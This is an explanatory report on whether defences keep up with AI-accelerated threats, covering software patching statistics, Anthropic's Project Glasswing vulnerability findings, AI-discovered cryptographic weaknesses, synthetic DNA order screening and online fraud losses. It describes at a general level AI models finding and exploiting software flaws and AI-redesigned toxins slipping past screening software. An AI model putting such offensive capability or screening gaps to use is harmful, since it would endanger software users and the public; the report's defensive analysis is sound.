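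On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It copied itself far more often than he had planned and disabled about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. System administrators had no agreed way to warn one another or share a remedy. Within weeks, DARPA funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate warnings and remedies.

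The worms of the early 2000s exposed a different weakness, which was that many people were slow to install patches. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes, even though Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. In October 2003, the company began releasing patches on a fixed day each month so that administrators could plan for them.

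The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) compares the present with the late 1990s, when companies put new capabilities ahead of security, partly because capabilities are easy to demonstrate and security is hard to measure. Major incidents then led to safer programming practices, a cybersecurity profession, reporting rules and cyber insurance. The National Academies conclude that flaws can persist for a long time when security falls behind, and that closing the gap takes regulation and market incentives as well as technology.

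This history supports the adaptation argument, but it also shows that adaptation can be slow. Fifteen years passed between the Morris worm and monthly patches, but defenders today have a lead of only a few months.

### Patching before the models of 2026

Verizon publishes a widely used annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 22,000 breaches and ends in October 2025. It pays special attention to a catalogue kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, of flaws that attackers are known to have used. An organisation that leaves one of these open is ignoring a demonstrated danger. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026) gives the main figures:

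| Measure | Previous year | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a catalogued flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of catalogued flaws fully repaired | 38% | 26% |
| Catalogued flaws that the median organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw | 20% | 31% |

All four measures got worse, but the AI models of 2026 can't be the reason, because the data end before their release.

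The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives the company's explanation that defenders worked as hard as before but had much more to do. It counts each catalogued flaw once per machine, so a flaw on 1,000 computers counts as 1,000 cases. Cases rose 78%, from 295.8 million in 2024 to 527.3 million in 2025. The share still open four weeks after the flaw entered the catalogue rose from 27% to 35%, even though defenders closed nearly 60% more cases within that time, about 343 million compared with about 216 million the year before.

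Abbasi also reports that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing the case stayed at nine days. Verizon's figure of 43 days is probably longer because it measures something different. An organisation can take a week or so to patch most of its machines and another month to patch the last few, and an attacker may need only one that is still unpatched.

Abbasi concludes that people have reached a limit and that only automated repair can close the gap. Qualys sells tools for automated repair, but its own figures leave room for doubt. In 2022, about 45% of cases were still open after four weeks (31 million of 68.7 million). By 2024 that share had fallen to 27%, even though the number of cases had more than quadrupled, so organisations can evidently handle a growing workload for a while. 2025 was a bad year after two good ones, and it is too early to say whether it marks a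 limit.

Defenders would have an easier task if they knew which flaws attackers would use. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 serious flaws disclosed in 2025 that attackers are confirmed to have exploited, up from 71 the year before but still only 0.8% of disclosures. A company that picked the right flaws to fix first could leave more than 99% for later. That would be less safe if exploits became easier to build, because attackers would have less reason to be selective. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) describes an early sign of this, in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

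### Why the time to exploit is negative

Mandiant, a part of Google that investigates breaches, measures how long attackers take to use a flaw, counting from the day its patch comes out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average for 2018 as 63 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated average of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attackers typically used a flaw a week before its patch existed.

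An average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers use one flaw 30 days before its patch, another 4 days after and a third 5 days after. The average is minus seven days, but prompt patching would still have stopped two of the three attacks. The measure also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. It still shows that patching alone comes too late for an important group of attacks.

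Against those attacks, defenders have to limit what an intruder can reach and notice the intrusion quickly. The results are mixed. Kutscher reports that in 52% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the organisation detected the intrusion itself rather than hearing about it from outsiders, up from 43% the year before. But the median time that intruders stayed undetected rose from 11 days to 14. Some criminal groups break in and then pass the access to another group, and the median time before that handover has dropped from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Security teams that once had hours to respond to a minor alert may now have almost no time.

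Victims seem to be getting better at recovering. CyberScoop reports that 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data said they had not paid, and that the median payment fell from $150,000 to almost $140,000. But over the same period, ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%, and Mandiant found attackers destroying backups so that victims could not recover without paying.

Sources disagree on how much of this is due to AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes AI as "accelerating attacks from months to hours". Mandiant, after more than 500,000 hours of investigations, does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. It attributes the vast majority to ordinary human and organisational failures. Both could be right if AI made some attackers faster without giving them new ways in.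 The time to exploit had been falling for years before AI could help much, so defences were already under strain.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected defenders instead, so that they could repair their software before other developers had similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, lists 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access.

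The model found flaws that people had missed for years, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in a line of code in video software, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run that line five million times without detecting the flaw.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. One network security company's latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

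Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depend on volunteers. Anthropic reported how far the serious flaws had got:

| Stage, at 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
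| Serious flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported serious flaws known to have patches | 75 |

About nine in ten of the findings that people checked were real, which is a good result for an automated tool, but only 14% of the reported serious flaws had patches. Anthropic gave three reasons: many of the 90-day periods had only just begun, some maintainers release patches without announcing them, and Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system.

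Anthropic's spending also favoured discovery. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to write patches too, and by June many were doing so, but a volunteer with too many reports also needs hours of help from skilled people.

### Five months later

Later figures show how much of the delay was a matter of time. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, records the dashboard's totals for 22 May. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November. Both counts cover open-source flaws of every severity, so they are larger than the 530 and 75 above.

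| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have patches | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a known patch almost tripled. On average, maintainers received about 21 reports a day from Anthropic and released about three patches a day. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about three-fifths of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later, long after the 90-day disclosure period had ended. That period therefore can't explain most of the delay.

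Some of the backlog may be harmless. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,129 flaws without an outside check, so this figure includes mistakes and minor bugs. Maintainers sometimes decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. The two columns also aren't perfectly comparable. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings before the November update, which left some totals below October's.

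Possible flaws also wait for review before anyone contacts a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The dashboard counts a flaw as repaired once a patch is released, even if few people have installed it.

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, checked Anthropic's figures in September, when the total stood at 26,153 findings. Its report, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), notes that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while Anthropic's public list of individual findings showed only 202 as fixed. Garrity could not reconcile the two. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with only 51.3% for maintainers. If that pattern is general, the headline totals of serious flaws are much too high, though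 even half of them would take a lot of work to fix.

Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. This is good news for the software's users, but it also shows that other defenders can find the same flaws independently, which means attackers can too.

The best-known sceptic is Schneier, who had warned about AI finding loopholes by itself. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, he called the April launch a successful publicity play. Two months later, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejected the claim that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. He thought it strange that almost none of the flaws had patches, said there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

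Some of these doubts now have answers. AISI's tests are independent evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at completing attacks, though not that it was better at finding flaws. The patches are missing because maintainers are short of time. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, then the details once the disclosure period ends, so outsiders can check that it didn't change the finding in between. But the mismatch Garrity found supports Schneier's demand for better data.

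### Who is keeping up

Companies that fix their own code are doing best. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic says the companies were faster largely because they don't have to go through a disclosure process or wait for volunteers.

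Volunteers are in a much worse position. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers also receive a flood of poor reports that other people have written with AI. The maintainer of cURL, a data transfer tool, received five findings from Mythos: one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, backlogs have forced some programmes that accept flaw reports, including cURL's, to close. AI has so far made the checking step slower for these projects.

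Small firms depend on what their suppliers do. A shop that rents its booking system over the internet gets a patch when the supplier installs it, which is a good reason to begin with suppliers, as Glasswing did. A firm that runs its own server has to install the patch itself, and may have nobody assigned to do it. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

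Old equipment may have no patch available, or may be unable to run software that detects intruders. Mandiant describes spies who target routers and similar network devices, which often can't run standard security tools and store little evidence of an intrusion. Intruders using one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their records for only 90 days. Better tools for finding flaws do little for equipment that can't be patched or monitored, and its owner may have to replace it.

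The lead that Glasswing gave defenders may already be over. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, as Barry estimates, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive in October or November 2026. Mozilla used the time well, but the maintainers of open-source software with the 4,458 flaws that have no known patch needed longer.

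### Attackers first, defenders perhaps later

The National Academies' experts expect AI to favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time an attacker needs for tasks such as finding flaws, building exploits and deceiving people. Defenders have to monitor systems, judge whether alerts are real, coordinate several teams and install patches without interrupting anything important. These tasks are harder to speed up because they depend on other people and systems. Defenders also have to protect every possible way in, because an attacker needs only one.

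In the longer term, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* considers a lasting advantage for defenders possible. Most organisations now check their security periodically. With AI, they could find flaws, repair them and watch for intruders continuously, using an up-to-date picture of all their systems. Defenders can see inside their own networks and attackers mostly can't, so AI that makes better use of that information favours defenders. AI could also catch flaws before a program is released, when developers can fix them without disclosing them or needing users to install an update.

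The experts don't say when the balance would shift, but they say it depends on investment, better incentives and cooperation between companies and governments. They think restricting access to the best models could gain time but wouldn't work permanently. AI companies, which also sell the tools, were more confident in an open letter they signed in August. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes their promise that decisive use of "the defenders' window" would make the digital world much more secure.

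The evidence from 2026 fits the near-term half of this judgement, since finding flaws sped up first and repair is lagging. But the backlog of unrepaired flaws doesn't measure damage, and the National Academies' experts point out that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. The long-term half rests more on reasoning than on data. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, extra effort on both sides begins to favour defenders once they have found most of the flaws. This can be tested, because if defenders were near that point, repeated scans of the same code would find fewer and fewer new flaws. Anthropic's totals can't show this, because the company keeps adding projects, but it could publish the results for the projects it scanned first.

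### Advance warning about cryptography

Defenders got an unusual amount of warning on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps data private and proves who sent it, and nearly every online payment and login depends on it. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no ordinary patch can remove them and users have to switch to different methods.

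Because cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to break some of today's systems, NIST, the US standards agency, had already approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. The companies said that the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Defenders are therefore much better placed than with an ordinary flaw, for which somebody has to write a patch after it is discovered.

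The companies promptly told the US government about the weaknesses, before the public knew, and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting the most sensitive government networks, called for an immediate acceleration of the switch to post-quantum cryptography. Hale's *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) reports that the agency said it did so because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed faster switching the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

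Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government have said which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses break those standards or only undermine some of their assumptions. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a separate joint statement that found no "immediate and widespread threat".

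Withholding details makes it harder for attackers to repeat the discovery, but it also prevents a hospital or a bank from working out which of its systems to change first. It also allowed rumours to spread, and Johnson describes speculation that banks and large parts of the internet would become vulnerable within days or weeks. Many people confused the secret findings with research Anthropic had just published on theoretical weaknesses related to two of the post-quantum methods. Those weaknesses are not serious enough for anyone to stop using the methods.

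Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature method and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk. The greater secrecy in December fits Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning about locks, since this remedy will also take years to spread. But secrecy gains only limited time, because two companies found weaknesses independently and, as they acknowledge, laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

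Timetables for switching to quantum-resistant encryption vary. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and to switch their most critical systems earlier. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) mentions a deadline of 1 January 2027 for US national security systems. That date applies to new purchases, according to AiSeek's Japanese summary of the official timetable, *NSA、国家安全保障システム全体で耐量子暗号への即時移行を要請* (2026). Older national security equipment has until 2030. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is 1 January 2031.

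If an attacker found the weaknesses in December 2027 and they were practical to exploit, Anthropic and OpenAI would already have switched. An agency that replaced its last old equipment in 2030 would be exposed for at least two years, despite having had the same public warning.

For many organisations, the work begins with finding out which cryptographic methods they use. The R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's list of six steps starts with this inventory. An old payment terminal or industrial controller may contain methods that its owner has never heard of. Otto adds that readiness now depends more on being able to change methods easily than on choosing one that will never fail. Anthropic's research on the post-quantum methods is a good reason to build systems that allow such changes.

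Even a fast switch to quantum-resistant encryption can't protect communications intercepted before the switch. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, which they could read if they later learn to break the encryption. The NSA also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later, so an organisation that buys it now could be adding to the equipment it will have to replace.

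## Whether defences keep pace in biology and fraud

Software makers can repair a flaw after the first attack and send the patch to millions of computers. Defenders have much less room for error in biology, where one successful attack could kill millions of people and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. They have more room in fraud, where attacks are constant but rarely kill anyone.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

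Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Scientists use it to develop vaccines and gene therapies, but someone could also use it to build a dangerous virus. Before shipping an order, a supplier can check whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin and whether the customer has a good reason to want it.

IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide for policymakers and funders, draws on a comparison of more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt a biological attack. DNA orders looked the most promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and a supplier can learn far more about a buyer's intentions from a DNA sequence than from an order for pipettes. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide, so they have an interest in the conclusion. *Nucleic acid synthesis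 screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also treats DNA orders as the key place to intercept misuse.

The price of synthetic DNA now deters few people. Building the poliovirus genome from scratch cost scientists $300,000 in 2002, and the same material now costs less than $1,000. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon, but for most of the time since 2002, AI could not help anyone try.

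### A repair that came before any known attack

In 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and two colleagues used AI to redesign a known toxin and found that screening software mostly failed to recognise the new versions. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, virtually all the new versions passed four DNA companies' checks. The biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council read their paper at a workshop and told Horvitz he probably shouldn't distribute it.

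The researchers worked on a fix for the screening software before they published. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science* that October, describes how thousands of redesigned sequences got past the software and how a team from several sectors updated it. The test covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. GlobalSpec reports that the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences.

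The missed 3% may be less dangerous than it sounds, because the sequences were computer predictions and nobody knows how many would have worked as toxins. IFP's guide mentions laboratory tests in which harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function. This unreliability protects people only until AI gets better at designing proteins.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested the four repaired tools on much shorter pieces of DNA, which are harder to detect. Two reliably detected pieces of just 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, without further changes. The other two improved after an upgrade.

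This case went as supporters of the adaptation argument hope. Researchers found the weakness first, told few people, repaired it within about two years and then looked for more. DNA companies around the world use the same few screening tools, so repairing four programs could improve many companies' checks. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison with door locks, which have to be fixed one building at a time, therefore doesn't apply here.

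But fixing screening software doesn't help at a company that doesn't screen. IFP therefore considers AI-assisted evasion less urgent than getting more suppliers to screen. SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype, puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without harming their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way for suppliers to be more confident about what they ship. But it too would help only if suppliers looked for the mark, and an attacker could choose a design tool that doesn't add one.

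### How much the checks cover

Published figures on screening coverage seem to conflict. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, less than 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Yet ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026), an advocacy report, cites experts who estimate that only 20% of orders go unscreened.

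Both figures can be right if the largest suppliers screen and handle most of the orders. Some small suppliers may also screen without announcing it. The figure for orders is less useful for judging security because it describes ordinary customers, who choose a supplier on price and quality, while an attacker would look for one that doesn't screen.

IFP's guide argues that screening by only some DNA suppliers can still deter attackers who don't know which ones screen. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it because thieves couldn't tell which cars did. The comparison is a little too hopeful, since police can return a stolen car, but an attacker who gets the DNA may have used it before police arrive.

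The guide also describes a model in which an attacker places an order, may get caught, and may try again. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect of coverage. Suppose the attacker picks suppliers at random, screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and after each catch there is a 50% chance that the police stop the attacker or the attacker gives up.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
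|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the attacker's chance of success by only five percentage points, while going from 80% to 100% reduces it by 26. In IFP's fuller model, patchy screening also helped little, and results improved rapidly once coverage passed 50 to 60%. IFP's target is for more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030.

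The results in the table depend heavily on two assumptions. If nobody follows up a blocked order, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed at any coverage in the table, so reporting suspicious orders is as important as refusing them. If attackers know which suppliers don't screen, they can simply order from one of them, and 80% coverage is hardly better than 20%. IFP therefore advises against publishing lists of suppliers that screen.

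Many suppliers have little reason to pay for screening. IFP estimates that checking a customer by hand costs about $14, on an order that typically costs $70 to $210. AI can lower this cost for defenders. One study found that AI-assisted checks cost $1.18 and were at least as accurate. But the supplier still pays for a benefit that goes to the public. Zakaria and colleagues call this a free-rider problem, because a company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver faster. A British analysis estimated that society would gain £3.50 for each £1 spent on mandatory screening.

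A promise to screen doesn't guarantee good screening either. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as a fictitious customer. Most suppliers, including most of those in the industry's screening consortium, shipped material that should have prompted questions. IFP notes that other specialists hotly debated the study's methods, but adds that several unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

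### The laws of 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that adds penalties and independent checks to US screening of synthetic DNA orders for the first time. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that anyone with federal funding for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

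NIST will write the standards and test the screening software and the suppliers. An earlier framework, from 2024, let suppliers vouch for themselves. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. A new machine must not run any job that an approved screening tool hasn't cleared.

Specialists welcomed the policy but found gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, says that Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that a pathogen can be altered without ordering its DNA.

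The largest gap is private research. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. A supplier that serves both federally funded and other customers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires it to. The policy may also make it harder to keep attackers from learning which suppliers screen orders, because buyers need to know which ones have a certificate.

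Congress could close this gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write rules for the industry, and the House has its own bill. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the groups of signatories). A mandate would benefit companies that already screen, because they would no longer have to compete with companies that don't.

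Rules elsewhere vary widely, as Mehta and Hopkins show:

| Place | What suppliers must do | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screen, in order to sell to federally funded researchers | Issued in November, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Screen all orders, or pay fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Nothing, though official guidance recommends screening | Published in 2024 |
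| New Zealand | Screen all orders | Bill stalled over unrelated provisions |
| China | Nothing, though some large suppliers screen voluntarily | No national policy |

China matters most among the countries without a mandate because, by IFP's count, it has a third of the roughly 200 makers of gene-length DNA, compared with a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. American rules can still influence foreign companies because US buyers account for 30 to 40% of the world's purchases. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

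Progress on nucleic acid screening has been slow by the standards of AI. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American practice as a series of "reactive steps" that began after the poliovirus experiment of 2002. The new policy will be in full force in October 2027, 25 years after that experiment. But governments and companies were reacting to demonstrations rather than an attack, so they learned without anyone dying.

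### After an outbreak begins

Screening only reduces the chance of an attack, so people also need to detect an outbreak early and protect themselves from it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) concludes that the US system is structurally unable to detect and respond to some kinds of threat. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test and uses the monitoring failures it exposed to plan a disease monitoring system that runs all the time.

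Early detection matters because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, an outbreak that authorities notice two weeks sooner will be about 11 times (2^(14/4)) smaller when they start responding. A smaller outbreak is easier to contain, and more people can avoid infection until a vaccine is ready.

As in software, AI helps most with the first step, which for vaccines is design. IFP's guide notes that scientists can now design a vaccine within days of an outbreak's start. But even in the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, people in low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Factories, regulators and public trust all limit the pace of the later steps, which determine how long people remain exposed.

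Hospitals can stockpile masks and other protective equipment years before a pathogen appears, and the equipment will work against many airborne diseases. Gronvall would put more money into vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Because these would also save lives in a natural pandemic, they are easier to justify than a defence that is useful only in an attack.

### What national security professionals expect

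In the national security survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 52% of respondents said that AI favours the attacker in biological and chemical weapons, and only 12% thought defence was keeping pace. More respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on dual-use biological research (64%) than about its effect on the chemical equivalent (41%). A third (33%) said that AI already adds meaningfully to the risk of biological weapons, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years.

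The 52% result is less striking when compared with the survey's section on cybersecurity, where 57% expected AI to favour attackers. Respondents may believe that AI helps attackers in general, in which case the result doesn't show that they consider biology unusually hard to defend. However, far more people could die if defenders lost their advantage in biology than in cybersecurity.

Some respondents objected that the hard part has always been producing a pathogen, spreading it and planning the attack, not designing it. The 2025 novice trial gives this some support, because few participants finished the core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

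This objection is a good reason to think the risk is low, but a weaker reason to think AI isn't increasing it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a workable design, a 5% chance of producing it and a 10% chance of spreading it. The chance of success is then 1 in 2,000. If AI raises the first figure to 80% without making production or delivery any easier, the chance of success rises eightfold to 1 in 250, though most attackers still fail.

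Respondents also disagreed about whether small groups or states are the main threat. Screening matters much more against small groups, because a government with its own weapons programme can make its own DNA. Defence against such a government would have to rely mostly on early detection and vaccines.

### Losses to online crime

The losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that complaints rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, passing a million for the first time. Fraud accounted for about 453,000 of the 2025 complaints and more than $17.7 billion of that year's losses.

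The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3, breaks down the losses by type:

| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise, such as false payment instructions | $3 billion |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $929 million |
| Impersonating the government | $798 million |
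| Credit card and cheque fraud | $282 million |

The largest losses come from crimes in which victims usually send the money themselves. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) quotes the FBI's finding that criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency investment scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. These enterprises could use AI to replace workers as well as to deceive people better.

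The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how far reported losses would rise. These are the median expert's forecasts:

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

If progress is rapid, the experts expected a one-in-four chance of losses of $93 billion or more in 2031. Many expected AI-enabled deception to be a main cause, through faked voices and video, automated selection of targets and personalised messages. Those who predicted high losses thought old computer systems and ordinary human behaviour would remain easy to exploit.

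Reported fraud losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasts imply slower growth until 2031, at about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. If the recent rate continued, losses would reach about $86 billion by 2031. The experts therefore expect AI to make fraud worse than it would otherwise be, but they also expect something, perhaps better defences or a shortage of new victims, to slow its growth.

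### Why rising losses don't prove that defences are failing

The FBI's figures include only reported losses, and CyberScoop notes that an unknown number of victims never report. IC3 used to receive a few thousand complaints a month and now receives nearly 3,000 a day, partly because more people are victims and perhaps partly because more people know where to report. If true losses stayed at $40 billion a year but the share reported rose from a quarter to a half, the official total would double.

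Losses also grow with the number of payments and the number of attempts. Suppose criminals try 10 million scams one year and 1% succeed, leaving 100,000 victims. Three years later, they try 40 million, and better defences have cut the success rate to 0.5%. The number of victims has doubled to 200,000, even though the defences stop a larger share of scams. To judge whether defences have improved, one would need to know how many attempts failed, but people rarely report failed scams to the FBI.

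AI is responsible for only part of the increase. IC3 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 report, and found 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Even if none of those losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about 8% of the $10.6 billion increase since 2022.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million a floor, which is reasonable, since a victim may not know that AI wrote an email or imitated a voice. If the true figure were five times as high, AI would account for at most 42% of the increase. Some of those scams would have succeeded without AI, so its contribution could be lower. Cryptocurrency, which was useful to criminals before AI was, played a part in $11.3 billion of the 2025 losses.

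For the same reasons, the FBI's totals can't show which changes by banks and regulators have worked. The $282 million in card and cheque fraud may leave out most such fraud, because someone who finds a strange charge on a card will usually call the bank, not the FBI. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that banks have succeeded by blocking suspicious card payments. A proper test of a new measure, such as a rule that banks refund scam victims or hold unusual transfers for a day, would use the banks' own records. It would compare attempts, blocked payments and losses before and after the change, preferably with a comparison group of banks that had not changed anything, and check whether criminals had moved to another kind of payment.

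### How quickly defenders can learn

Banks can run such tests quickly. For example, a hypothetical bank might have a million customers, 1% of whom fall for a scam each year, or about 830 a month. The bank shows half its customers a new warning before they make a risky payment. If the warning prevents a fifth of the scams, after a month there will be about 330 victims in that group and about 415 in the other. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the bank can keep the warning and test the next idea.

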